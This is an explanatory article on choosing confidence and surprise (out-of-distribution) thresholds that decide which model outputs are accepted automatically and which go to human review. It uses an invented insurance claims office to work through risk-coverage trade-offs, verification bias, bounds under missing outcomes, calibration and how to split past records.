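# Setting confidence and out-of-distribution thresholds for automated decisions from past cases

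## The two thresholds and what they decide

Many organisations use a statistical model to make routine decisions, such as whether to pay an insurance claim or which department should get a support ticket. The model returns an output for every case, including those it is likely to get wrong. One remedy is to act on the output only where past experience suggests it is reliable, and to have a person decide the rest. Researchers call this a reject option or selective prediction, or selective classification when the output is one of a fixed set of categories. To apply it, the organisation gives each case a score and uses records of past cases to choose a cut-off on that score.

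The rule described here uses two scores. A confidence score is a number attached to the model's output that should be higher when the output is more likely to be correct. A surprise score is higher the less an input resembles past cases. Write *c* for the lowest confidence the organisation will tolerate and *s* for the highest surprise:

> Accept the output automatically if confidence ≥ *c* and surprise ≤ *s*. Otherwise send the case to review.

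Automatic acceptance means acting on the model's output without human review, and review means that a person decides the case. Both conditions must hold for acceptance, so a case with a surprise score above *s* goes to review however high its confidence score is. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) gives the same rule for image classifiers, except that its second score is higher, rather than lower, for familiar images.

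A case goes to a reviewer if it fails either check. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) point out in the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* that this simple "or" rule is enough as long as nobody needs to know why a case was sent. An office that does want to know should at least record the two results separately, because one case can fail both checks.

*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) uses "dual threshold" in a different sense, to mean an upper and a lower cut-off on a single probability. When deciding whether two database records describe the same person, for example, the system accepts the match above the upper cut-off, rejects it below the lower one, and sends cases in between to a person. Both cut-offs concern confidence, and neither checks whether the input is unusual.

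### An ambiguous claim and a strange one

In an invented example, a claims office uses a model that proposes to pay or refuse each claim. A customer reports a water stain under the kitchen sink. The policy covers a burst pipe but excludes slow seepage, and the photographs fit either. The office has handled hundreds of similar claims, so the surprise score is low. It paid about half of them, and the model's confidence in "pay" is 0.55. A surprise threshold alone would let this claim through, but the confidence threshold stops it.

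Another customer claims for a home battery that caught fire in the garage. The office has never handled a claim for a home battery, but the file contains an invoice, a fire-service report and a same-day notification. All three were associated with payment in past claims, and the model outputs "pay" with 0.99 confidence. Even a reasonably strict confidence threshold would accept this claim, so only the surprise threshold might catch it.

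Hendrickx and colleagues call holding back the water-stain claim ambiguity rejection, and holding back the battery claim novelty rejection. Ambiguity arises when the recorded facts do not settle the answer, or when the model is too simple for the true pattern (a straight line fitted to a curve). More past cases of the same kind fix neither problem. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) also lists wrong labels in the training data as a cause of ambiguity. Novelty arises because no set of past cases covers every situation, sensors break, conditions change, and some people design inputs to mislead a model.

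A model can be very confident about an input unlike anything in its training data because most classifiers estimate only how likely each answer is given the input, not how common the input itself is. Logistic regression, for example, computes its confidence in "pay" as 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z increases with distance from the boundary between "refuse" and "pay". Suppose one measured quantity ran from 0 to 10 in all past cases, with the boundary at 5 and z equal to the quantity minus 5. At 5 the confidence in "pay" is 0.50, and at 8 it is 0.95. At 30, three times the largest past value, it differs from 1 only in the eleventh decimal place. The formula depends only on distance from the boundary, so it gives the same confidence whether or not any past case lies nearby.

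Large neural networks are more complex, but they have the same problem. Standard classifiers may return high-confidence predictions even on arbitrary inputs, according to *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023). The Alan Turing Institute's *Confidence Thresholding*, a practical guide to routing cases by confidence, lists the same limitation.

*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) gives two reasons not to drop the confidence threshold and screen for strangeness alone. Even a perfect detector of foreign inputs passes every ordinary case that the model gets wrong. Real detectors are imperfect and also hold back some ordinary cases that the model would have got right. The second problem remains when the office uses both thresholds, so some strange-looking claims will go to review even though the model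 would have decided them correctly.

### Where the idea comes from

The reject option began with machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated reading badly printed or noisy characters as a statistical decision in which the machine may decline to name the character. Chow assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and minimised the expected loss. Later work reduced this rule to a cut-off on the probability of the most likely answer. The 1957 paper also posed the problem as finding the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. Rejecting cases because they are far from past data is a separate line of work, and Hendrickx and colleagues cite Dubuisson and Masson's 1993 paper for the name "distance rejection".

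Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the idea to already trained deep networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). They used the highest class score as the confidence score and set the cut-off with an algorithm that guarantees a chosen error limit with high probability. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they guaranteed an error of 2% with probability 99.9% while the network still answered almost 60% of the test images. An answer counted as right if the true label was among the network's five best guesses. Their paper covers only confidence. Papers that handle both difficult and foreign cases in a single system followed in the 2020s. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) shows that the ideal rule uses a weighted sum of the two scores instead of checking each separately.

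### Past cases, new cases and foreign ones

The office chooses its thresholds using a calibration set, which consists of past cases with known outcomes that were not used to train the model. Training cases are unsuitable because the model makes fewer mistakes on them than it will on new cases. Liang and colleagues set a confidence threshold by computing the score for every calibration case, checking whether the model's output was correct, and picking the threshold that meets the target.

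Whether the threshold's guarantee holds for new cases depends on how much they resemble the old ones. The usual assumption is exchangeability, which means that past and new cases could trade places in the sequence without changing their joint probability. Suppose the 2,000 past claims and the next one to arrive are each written on a card, and the cards are shuffled. The claims are exchangeable if nothing written on the cards gives a clue to which came last. The new claim is then as likely as any other to be the strangest of the 2,001. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues note that this is a slightly weaker assumption than the textbook one of independent draws from one fixed distribution, but it is still a strong one. It fails if the policy wording changes in June, or if a fraud ring learns which claims go through unread.

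The general term for such a break is distribution shift, a change between the past cases and the new ones, either in the inputs or in how inputs relate to outcomes. More claims from a newly insured region would change the inputs. A court ruling that makes seepage claims payable would change the right answer for the same claims. Liang and colleagues single out a harsher kind of shift, in which the correct answer is not one of the model's possible outputs. For example, if a claim belongs with the fraud unit but the model can only output "pay" or "refuse", both outputs are wrong.

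An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a source or population other than the one that produced the past cases. Some papers use the term more narrowly. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) applies it only to inputs whose true category is missing from the training categories, so every accepted OOD input is an error. Under the wider definition, the model can get an OOD input right.

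The surprise score measures how unusual a claim looks, which is only indirect evidence of whether it is OOD, meaning it came from a different source than the past cases. A genuine claim for a stolen harp may be the only one in ten years and still come from the office's ordinary customers. A forged claim copied from an old genuine one looks normal but comes from a different source. The threshold *s* will send the harp claim to review but not the forgery.

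### What stricter thresholds cost

Two numbers describe how any pair of thresholds performs:

> coverage = accepted cases ÷ all cases
>
> accepted-set error rate = wrong accepted cases ÷ accepted cases

The literature calls the second number selective risk. *GLiDE* (2026), a paper on a fast decision model, gives both numbers as simple counts for a rule that uses only a confidence threshold. Adding a surprise threshold changes which cases count as accepted but not the formulas. Definitions vary a little between papers. Li and colleagues count every accepted OOD input as an error and compute coverage over the ordinary inputs only, so their figures are not directly comparable with those based on the definitions above.

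Raising the confidence threshold *c* can never increase coverage, because it only removes accepted cases. It usually lowers the error rate among the cases still accepted, but this depends on the score. If wrong outputs get high scores as often as right ones, a higher threshold accepts fewer cases at the same error rate. The risk-coverage curve plots the error rate against coverage for every possible threshold, and a good confidence score keeps the curve low.

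Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, measured the trade-off for a small language model that answered questions, nearly all of them about a given passage of text. Their best confidence score came from a simple classifier that uses the model's internal state to estimate whether the answer is correct. When they accepted every answer, 81% were right. Accepting 85.5% of the answers raised accuracy to 90%, accepting 62.1% raised it to 95%, and reaching 97% required cutting coverage to 38.2%. Raising accuracy from 95% to 97% reduced coverage slightly more than raising it from 90% to 95%. They chose and tested these cut-offs on the same answers, which can make the results look better than they are, but coverage hardly changed when they used separate parts of the data for choosing and testing.

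In the same experiment, the error rate depended heavily on which answers were counted. At the 95% setting, 5% of accepted answers were wrong, and these errors made up about 3% of all answers. The remaining errors went to review, where 43% of answers were wrong. A reviewer who sees only that queue will think the model's accepted answers are much less accurate than they are.

All of this holds for cases like those in the calibration set. When Alves and Vermeersch applied the same cut-off of 0.5 to six collections of questions not used in training, accuracy among the accepted answers fell from 95% to 88%. The model was less accurate on the new questions overall (65% right), and the scores had also shifted. Alves and Vermeersch could not separate the two effects.

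Li and colleagues tested how much a second score adds, using a network trained to sort small photographs into 100 categories and a test set that included foreign images. When the foreign images were plainly different, such as handwritten digits and textures, the error rate averaged over all levels of coverage was 36.8% with confidence alone. Adding the most helpful surprise-type score lowered it to 31.3%. When the foreign images were ordinary photographs of other things, the same score lowered the error rate only from 20.3% to 20.1%. The measure somewhat overstates these gains because it uses the best pair of thresholds for the test data itself, so two scores can never do worse than confidence alone. The difference between the two kinds of foreign image is more informative than the gains themselves, since it shows that a surprise threshold of this sort helps with the battery fire but much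 less with a claim that is foreign in some subtle way.

### The claims office in numbers

The numerical examples from here on use the invented claims office. It has a calibration set of 2,000 past claims with verified outcomes, and it fixed four candidate confidence thresholds before looking at the model's results on those claims. It wants an accepted-set error rate of at most 2%. The counts below apply only the confidence threshold.

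| Confidence threshold *c* | Claims accepted | Coverage | Errors among them | Accepted-set error rate | Claims sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 600 | 30% | 3 | 0.5% | 1,400 |
| 0.95 | 1,000 | 50% | 12 | 1.2% | 1,000 |
| 0.90 | 1,300 | 65% | 26 | 2.0% | 700 |
| 0.80 | 1,600 | 80% | 64 | 4.0% | 400 |

Each row includes the claims in the rows above it, so its error rate understates the rate among the claims it adds. Lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.95 adds 400 claims with 9 errors (2.3%). Lowering it to 0.90 adds 300 more with 14 errors (4.7%), and the 300 after that contain 38 (12.7%). At 0.90, the error rate across all accepted claims is exactly the 2% target, but the rate among claims that scored between 0.90 and 0.95 is more than twice that. A customer whose claim scored 0.91 therefore faces a higher risk of error than the target suggests.

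## What records of past decisions can and cannot show

The claims office's error counts depend on knowing, for each of the 2,000 past claims, whether the model's output was right. Many organisations have plenty of past cases but know this for only some of them. A past case is usable for setting thresholds if its record includes the inputs as they stood at decision time, the model's output and scores, and an outcome that someone verified without relying on that output or those scores.

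Claim files keep growing after the decision. A file opened today may include a repair invoice that arrived three weeks after the office paid, and a model that reads the invoice will do better on old claims than it can on new ones. The office therefore needs copies of its files as they stood when each decision was made. It doesn't need stored model outputs, because it can run the current model on those copies. It has to do this after every change of model anyway, since a score of 0.95 may correspond to different error rates in different models.

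### Decisions, findings and right answers

Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* for treating predictions, final decisions and outcomes as separate things. Suppose a reviewer refuses an insurance claim for a kitchen leak, judging it to be slow seepage, and a plumber later opens the wall and finds a burst pipe. The right decision under the policy was to pay. However, the right decision does not always follow from the later finding. If the customer's cover had lapsed, refusing the claim was correct even though the pipe had burst.

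Thresholds should be based on how often the model is correct, but many databases record only what reviewers decided, so offices measure how often the model agrees with them. Suppose reviewers decided 1,000 claims and got 50 wrong. Model A repeats 40 of those mistakes and makes 10 of its own. It disagrees with the reviewers on 20 claims and is wrong on 50, so its agreement is 98% but it is only 95% correct. Model B repeats 5 of the mistakes and also makes 10 of its own. It disagrees on 55 claims and is wrong on 15, so its agreement is 94.5% but it is 98.5% correct. When there are only two possible answers, agreement overstates correctness if the model repeats more than half of the reviewers' mistakes and understates it if the model repeats fewer. A model trained on those reviewers' decisions may well repeat most of them.

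Rechecking only the disagreements makes model A look even better. The office would find that the model was right in 10 of the 20 and calculate its accuracy as 99%, without checking the 40 shared mistakes. Laboratory scientists call this discrepant testing, and *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* gives it as an example of how bias enters a study. The paper also recommends the word "agreement" instead of the usual accuracy terms when the standard used for comparison is imperfect.

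A reference can also be too close to the model's inputs. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* reviewed 44 studies of models that detect inflammation at the tips of tooth roots. In 33 of them, the reference was a person's reading of the same image given to the model, and only 8 used an independent reference. In one study of human jaws, readers of a single X-ray film found 16% of the disease that tissue examination confirmed, though a study in dogs found a figure of 77% for ordinary dental X-rays. A model that perfectly copied the readers in the human study would score 100% against them and miss 84% of the disease. *TRIAGE*, a paper on evaluating clinical AI, describes the opposite error, in which a model can look inaccurate for a group of patients because doctors underdiagnosed that group.

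An office can get better answers from people who see neither the earlier decision nor the model's output. In *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria*, a study of screening for rheumatic heart disease, at least two members of a blinded panel read each confirmatory heart scan, and a third settled disagreements.

### Outcomes that depend on the decision

Even careful reviewers cannot solve every problem, because some decisions prevent anyone from learning the truth. If the office refuses a claim and the customer does not appeal, nobody inspects the pipe. Selective labels are outcomes that an organisation can observe only if an earlier decision allowed it to. A lender, for example, sees repayment only on the loans it granted. As D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, the evaluation data come from the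 same decision system that the new one is supposed to improve.

The gap matters because reviewers use information that never reaches the file, so unverified claims often differ from verified ones. A reviewer may refuse a claim after an evasive phone call, leaving a record identical to that of an honest claim that the office paid. If the model outputs "pay" for both, the office can check only the claim it paid, and the model's error rate looks lower than it is.

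Medical researchers have long studied this problem, which they call verification bias. It arises when only some patients receive the definitive test, and it distorts estimates of the accuracy of other tests (Arifin and Yusof, 2025, *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*). Doctors usually obtain a tissue diagnosis for a thyroid nodule only if surgeons remove it, so cancer is more common among verified nodules than among nodules overall. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing* explains that this tends to raise the share of positive results that are correct and lower the share of negative results that are correct. In breast screening, women whom the screen cleared may not be followed up. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* found that only 7 of 13 studies checked those women against a cancer registry.

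Selection can even reverse a model's ranking of cases. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) describes three models trained on electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) to predict which patients would have a coronary artery reopened or bypassed. That outcome is available only for patients whom doctors sent for catheterisation, an invasive examination of the arteries. The researchers measured the chance that a random patient with the outcome scores higher than a random patient without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. Among catheterised patients, it was between 0.740 and 0.770. Among untested patients, it was between 0.381 and 0.478, although the researchers had to use a different outcome for this group, serious heart events in the next 30 days.

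Their explanation is that doctors send a patient with a normal ECG for catheterisation mainly when something else worries them, such as symptoms or a blood test. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore be associated with disease, and the model learns to give normal ECGs high risk scores. The change of outcome might explain some of the drop, but probably not all of it, because models trained to detect particular types of heart attack still scored between 0.680 and 0.709 on the same untested patients and events. A claims model could fail in the same way if the office investigates tidy-looking files only after a tip-off.

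Some databases contain a default value where the outcome is unknown, which hides the fact that nobody checked. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, study medical data in which every untested patient counts as healthy. An office does the same if it treats every payment without a complaint as correct.

Automatic acceptance can create new gaps in the records, because nobody reviews the accepted claims. Lending has the reverse gap, because the lender sees outcomes only for applicants above its acceptance threshold. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that retraining on those applicants alone can produce a model arbitrarily far from the one that complete records would give. In their example, this happens even though the population never changes.

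### Worst-case bounds

Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 claims accepted at *c* = 0.95 had no verified outcome, and that the office found 8 errors among the other 700. If the model was right on all 300, the error rate is 8 in 1,000, or 0.8%. If it was wrong on all of them, the rate is 308 in 1,000, or 30.8%. For *n* accepted cases, of which *m* lack an outcome and *k* are known errors:

> *k* ÷ *n* ≤ accepted-set error rate ≤ (*k* + *m*) ÷ *n*

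The width of this range is *m* ÷ *n*, the share of outcomes that are missing, so adding more claims does not narrow it if the same share is missing. Counting unverified claims as correct gives the lower end, and dropping them gives 8 ÷ 700, or 1.1%, only one of many possible values. With 8 known errors, the office could leave at most 12 of the 1,000 outcomes missing and still show that the error rate in this sample meets its 2% target. The bounds also do not account for chance differences between these 1,000 claims and the next 1,000.

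Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) show in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that if the outcome is yes or no and selection is unrestricted, records alone cannot narrow the probability of "yes" among the unseen cases, because any value from 0 to 1 is consistent with them.

Comparing the accuracy of two rules is sometimes easier than measuring the accuracy of either one. If two models give the same output on every unverified claim, the missing outcomes add the same number of errors to both, so the office knows the difference in their errors exactly. Liu, Molinari and Velez also handle rules that disagree on unverified cases. They fill in each missing outcome with the existing rule's own decision, which favours that rule as much as possible. If their test finds that the existing rule can still be improved on, they can construct one alternative that is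 more accurate for both of two groups of people, whatever the missing outcomes are. The gap between the groups' rates of positive decisions is also no larger under this alternative than under the existing rule.

### Assumptions that narrow the range

A common assumption is that outcomes are missing at random given the recorded inputs, meaning that among claims with the same inputs, the model is wrong as often on unverified claims as on verified ones. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 accepted claims are large, and the office verified all of them and found 2 errors. The other 600 are small, and the office verified half of them and found 6 errors. Under this assumption, each verified small claim represents two small claims, so the estimated total is 2 + 12 = 14 errors, or 1.4%.

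Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, prove that weighting can correct at the same time for missing outcomes and for a change in the mix of cases. Each verified past case gets the weight

> (frequency of its inputs among new cases ÷ frequency among past cases) × (1 ÷ probability that such a case was verified)

The estimate is the weighted sum of errors divided by the number of past cases, verified or not. If small claims grow from 60% to 80% of accepted claims, the estimate rises from 1.4% to 1.7%.

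Their proof also requires that the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same, that every kind of case had some chance of being verified, and that the old records include every kind of new case. Nobody can directly confirm from the records alone that outcomes are missing at random or that the relationship is stable. In the phone-call example, outcomes are not missing at random, because the reviewer acted on something outside the file. In simulations by Schubert and colleagues, weighting on everything that drove the selection prevented the reversed ranking, but weighting on the model's inputs alone did not.

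Strict rules leave some kinds of case with no outcomes. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, examined 390,644 applications to the American lender LendingClub from 2012. The lender had issued no loans to the 180,903 applicants with a recorded credit score below 660, and no weighting can recover outcomes for that group. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) addresses a milder problem, in which the records contain only some of the factors behind the selection. It estimates an upper limit on the model's error and reports reasonable limits in simulated selection, even with only one of five factors recorded.

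An office can make the missing-at-random assumption true by choosing at random which claims to verify. The rheumatic heart study verified the results of every child who screened positive and of a random sample of those who screened negative, then estimated the missing diagnoses statistically.

Differences between reviewers can also narrow the range of possible error rates. Suppose the office assigns claims at random to a strict reviewer and a lenient one, and each receives 1,000 claims for which the model outputs "pay". The office later learns whether a claim was valid only if it was paid. The strict reviewer pays 600, of which 6 prove invalid, so the model's error rate on that set lies between 0.6% and 40.6%. The lenient reviewer pays 900, of which 27 prove invalid, so the range is 2.7% to 12.7%. Because the assignment was random, the two sets differ only by chance, and the narrower range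 applies to both.

*Leniency Designs* (2025), a manual for studies that use differences in leniency between reviewers, requires that the choice of reviewer affvery the outcome only through the decision. This condition fails if lenient reviewers investigate less and therefore miss invalid claims. The manual is about estimating the effects of decisions, so its statistical results do not directly give a model's error rate.

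A sensitivity limit caps how different the unverified cases may be. Mansouri writes the limit as a number Γ of at least 1. Among cases with the same recorded inputs, the odds of an outcome in the hidden cases must lie between 1/Γ and Γ times the odds in the observed ones. If the model is wrong on a share *p* of verified claims, its error rate on similar unverified claims then lies between

> *p* ÷ (*p* + Γ(1 − *p*)) and Γ*p* ÷ (1 − *p* + Γ*p*)

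For the 1,000 accepted claims, *p* is 8 ÷ 700. Treating them all as having the same recorded inputs gives these ranges:

| Γ | Errors among the 300 unverified claims | Error rate among all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | 1.14% |
| 2 | 1.7 to 6.8 | 0.97% to 1.48% |
| 3 | 1.2 to 10.1 | 0.92% to 1.81% |
| 5 | 0.7 to 16.4 | 0.87% to 2.44% |
| No limit | 0 to 300 | 0.8% to 30.8% |

The upper end exceeds the 2% target when Γ is above about 3.6. The office can then ask people who know the unverified claims whether a difference that large is plausible. Mansouri's own theorems concern a harder quantity, the average loss among the worst-predicted cases, and give the exact range of values that the records and the chosen Γ allow. In simulations, raising the sample from 1,000 to 100,000 cases cut the average width of the reported range from 0.614 to 0.147. Hidden outcomes accounted for 0.095 of that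 width, which more data of the same kind would not remove.

The office has to choose Γ from outside knowledge, and a value that is too low gives false precision. Mansouri tested this by hiding the outcomes of LendingClub loans whose repayment was known, using a rule that matched Γ = 3. At Γ = 3, the estimated ranges contained the true value in 11 to 14 of 20 trials, and in 19 or 20 after an allowance for estimation error. Without that allowance, no tested value below 2 produced a range that contained the true value.

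If nobody can recover an outcome, experts can estimate it. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), a paper on predicting neurological recovery, uses standard measures for cases where the outcome is certain. For the other cases, it compares the model's predictions with experts' estimates of what would have happened.

### Splitting the records

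Once the office has verified claims, it should divide them into four sets. It uses the first to train the model and the second to fit the scores, for instance by choosing which past claims the surprise score will compare new ones with. It uses the third, the calibration set of 2,000 claims, only to choose the thresholds, and the fourth to test the finished rule.

If a calibration claim is also among the claims used for comparison, its closest match is itself, so it looks less unusual than a new claim would. The office would then set *s* too low and send too many ordinary claims to review. The office chose *c* partly because the calibration claims happened to contain few errors, so testing on those same claims would probably underestimate the error rate for new ones. If the office changes a threshold after seeing the test result, it needs a new test set. In the breast-screening review, three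 simulation studies had not fixed the model's threshold in advance.

An office with few verified claims can reuse them through cross-fitting. It divides the claims into, say, five parts, fits the scores on four, applies them to the fifth, and repeats this until every part has been scored. Mansouri used this method for the LendingClub loans. Cross-fitting keeps each claim out of the fit used to score it, but the office still needs separate claims for the final test.

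A random split often puts claims from the same customer in both the training and test sets. The model can then fit details specific to that customer, which helps in the test but not with new customers. Schubert and colleagues kept all of a patient's ECGs in the same set; one of their datasets had 19,955 ECGs from 18,909 patients. An office that will mostly serve returning customers may want some customers to appear in both sets, so that the test resembles its future work.

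The split should also be by date, with the oldest claims for training and the newest for testing. A random split lets the model train on claims from the same storm as the test claims, and it hides any change over time.

Leakage occurs when the model receives information during development that it would not have for a new case. Examples include the late invoice and a status field that staff update after an investigation. Splitting by date does not remove either, because the extra information is in the file.

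Some periods do not belong in the calibration set. The right decision on a claim may have been different under an old policy wording. If reviewers could see the model's output, their decisions are not independent of it. Disputed claims take longest to settle, so the settled claims from the most recent months are easier than usual. The office should leave out those months, since removing only the unsettled claims would keep the bias. Whether to exclude a month with a severe storm is harder to decide, because leaving it out makes the past look calmer than the future may be. The office should decide what to exclude before it sees where the model went wrong.

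## Confidence scores and the cost of accepting an error

To set a confidence threshold from its calibration set, the office has to choose a score and decide how much worse an error is than a review.

### Common scores

A classifier usually gives each possible answer a probability. Write *p*₁ for the highest, *p*₂ for the second highest and *k* for the number of possible answers. Three common scores are:

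> highest class probability = *p*₁
>
> margin = *p*₁ − *p*₂
>
> entropy score = 1 − *H* ÷ log *k*, where *H* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + … + *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ)

*H* is the entropy, which is 0 when one answer has all the probability and highest when all answers are equally likely. The three scores put cases in the same order when there are two possible answers, but can order them differently when there are more. Suppose a model that sends support tickets to one of three departments outputs 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 for ticket A, and 0.70, 0.30 and 0 for ticket B. The highest class probability is 0.70 for both. The margin is larger for A (0.50 against 0.40), but the entropy score is larger for B (0.44 against 0.27).

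A cut-off chosen for one score does not carry over to another. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, studied Laya, a small model that picks from a list of options. On questions where Laya was right 68.8% of the time, its highest class probability averaged 0.718 and its entropy score averaged 0.469. But the entropy score ranked the answers nearly as well, with an error rate, averaged over all levels of coverage, of 19.7%, compared with 18.7% for the highest class probability.

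Language models that write free text allow two more scores. The first, agreement, is the share of repeated runs on the same case that give the most common answer, so 9 matching answers out of 10 score 0.9. The repeated runs multiply the computing required, and a model that makes the same mistake every time scores 1.0. The second, self-reported confidence, is a percentage the model gives when prompted for one. It needs only one run and works even when the supplier does not release the model's internal probabilities.

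### Ranking and calibration

A score ranks well if right outputs tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a random right output scores higher than a random wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing. A score is calibrated if its values are true frequencies, so that outputs scoring 0.95 are right 95% of the time. To measure calibration, researchers group outputs into bins by score and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

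> ECE = sum over bins of (share of outputs in the bin) × |average score − share right|

A confidence score can be well calibrated without ranking answers well, and vice versa. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model that always reports its overall accuracy has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero but cannot rank anything. Squaring calibrated scores preserves their ranking but makes them miscalibrated, because a score of 0.95 becomes about 0.90.

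*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.036 for self-reported confidence and 0.043 for agreement between runs. Chance could explain this gap, and the ECE comparison is loose because the two scores covered different sets of questions. But agreement had more than twice the resolution, which measures how far accuracy varies between outputs with different scores.

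In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a correction fitted to past answers cut the ECE of four models' self-reported confidence from 0.16–0.27 to 0.032 or less. However, the AUROC was only 0.53 to 0.60, and relabelling the confidence scale cannot raise it. Asking for confidence at a different point may help. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared the confidence models reported before and after answering. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on mathematics, the AUROC was 0.50 before and 0.79 after, though the gains on factual recall were modest.

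ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 unpublished four-option questions to 15 commercial models from 2025 and early 2026. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the reported probability and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), which both poor calibration and poor ranking make worse. Guessing at random and reporting 25% gives 0.1875. The best two models scored 0.103, and five of the 15 did worse than the guesser. They chose the questions to expose particular weaknesses, so the results do not predict how well a model would judge its own work on insurance claims.

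Which property the office needs depends on how it sets the cut-off:

| How the office sets the cut-off | What the score must do |
|---|---|
| Pick the lowest cut-off that met an error target on past cases | Rank well |
| Review a fixed number of the least confident cases | Rank well |
| Pick the cut-off that was cheapest on past cases | Rank well |
| Calculate the cut-off from costs, without looking at past errors | Be calibrated near the cut-off |
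| Combine the scores of several fields into one for the document | Be calibrated throughout |

Poor ranking is costly in every row, because the office must then review many right outputs to catch each wrong one.

### Recalibrating scores

Temperature scaling is the simplest correction for scores that are generally too high or too low. A classifier computes a number *z* for each answer before converting these numbers into probabilities. The method divides them all by a constant *T*, the temperature:

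> *pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ* ÷ *T*) ÷ (exp(*z*₁ ÷ *T*) + … + exp(*zₖ* ÷ *T*))

A temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. The office chooses the *T* that makes the correct answers in past cases as probable as possible overall. The model's top answer never changes. With two possible answers, the order of the cases by confidence doesn't change either, so an office that picks its cut-off from past errors would accept the same claims as before. With three or more answers, the order can change. Tickets A and B, which tied at 0.70, score 0.52 and 0.60 at *T* = 2.

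Temperature scaling does little for a model whose right and wrong outputs have similar scores. In *Pearls from Pebbles*, Vishwakarma, Chen and colleagues (2024) wanted to label images automatically with at most 5% errors, using a classifier that was right only 55% of the time. With the original scores, they labeled 2.9% of the images, with 10% errors. Temperature scaling raised coverage to 4.9%, but the error rate also rose, to 14%. A new score, trained to separate right outputs from wrong ones, reached 50% coverage with 3.4% errors.

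Recalibration helps more when it is done separately for kinds of question that need opposite corrections. Khan and Misri tested Laya on 1,065 synthetic questions, which they grouped by type and number of options. On questions with 12 options, its average confidence was 0.947, but it was right 72.2% of the time. On those with three to five options, it was slightly underconfident. These errors partly cancelled, so the overall ECE was 0.073, while the average over the groups was 0.143. Using a single temperature for all questions raised the overall ECE to 0.173. Using a separate temperature for each group cut the group average to 0.073, or to 0.099 when they tested on a collection of questions left out of the fitting.

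They then looked for cut-offs that would keep the error rate among accepted answers at or below 10%. They chose and tested the cut-offs by cross-fitting, using ten random splits of the questions.

| Rule | Coverage | Accepted-set error rate | Divisions that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off, original scores | 6.9% | 13.0% | 0 of 10 |
| One cut-off, recalibrated scores | 46.3% | 10.5% | 0 of 10 |
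| One cut-off per group, original scores | 45.4% | 10.3% | 4 of 10 |

The last two rows are so close that most of the gain must come from treating the groups separately, which an office can do without recalibrating anything. All three rules usually missed the target, partly because they left no margin for chance. A language model wrote and labelled the questions, so the percentages may not hold for real tickets.

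Tied scores limit how a cut-off can divide outputs. If 900 of 1,000 outputs score exactly 1.0, the office can accept at least 900 or none. This is a problem with self-reported confidence because, according to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. Scores based on agreement over ten runs can also tie, because they have at most ten possible values. Some recalibration methods create ties by replacing every score in a range with the same number.

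Ties can also cause a programming error. A program that sorts past cases by score and stops at the last row that meets the target error rate may stop in the middle of a tied group. The rule "accept if confidence ≥ *c*" then accepts the whole group and exceeds the target. Khan and Misri's published code has this flaw. The office should check the error rate only at the end of each tied group, or split ties with a second score that it chose in advance.

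### A cut-off is not an average

Rossum, which sells document-processing software, describes a default confidence cut-off of 0.975 for each field in its guide to a now-deprecated feature. The guide says that the scores are calibrated, so automatically processed documents should have an error rate of at most 2.5%. It also advises setting the cut-off at the desired average accuracy. This common reading treats the minimum confidence for accepting a field as the average accuracy of accepted fields, and the error rate per field as the error rate per document.

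If scores are calibrated and the cut-off is 0.975, a field that scores exactly 0.975 has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, and fields with higher scores have a lower chance. The accepted-set error rate is the average of (1 − score) over all accepted fields, so it is usually well below 2.5%. The claims office, whose scores are roughly calibrated, met its 2% target with a cut-off of 0.90. Setting the cut-off at 0.98 to get 98% accuracy would have sent 300 to 700 more claims to review.

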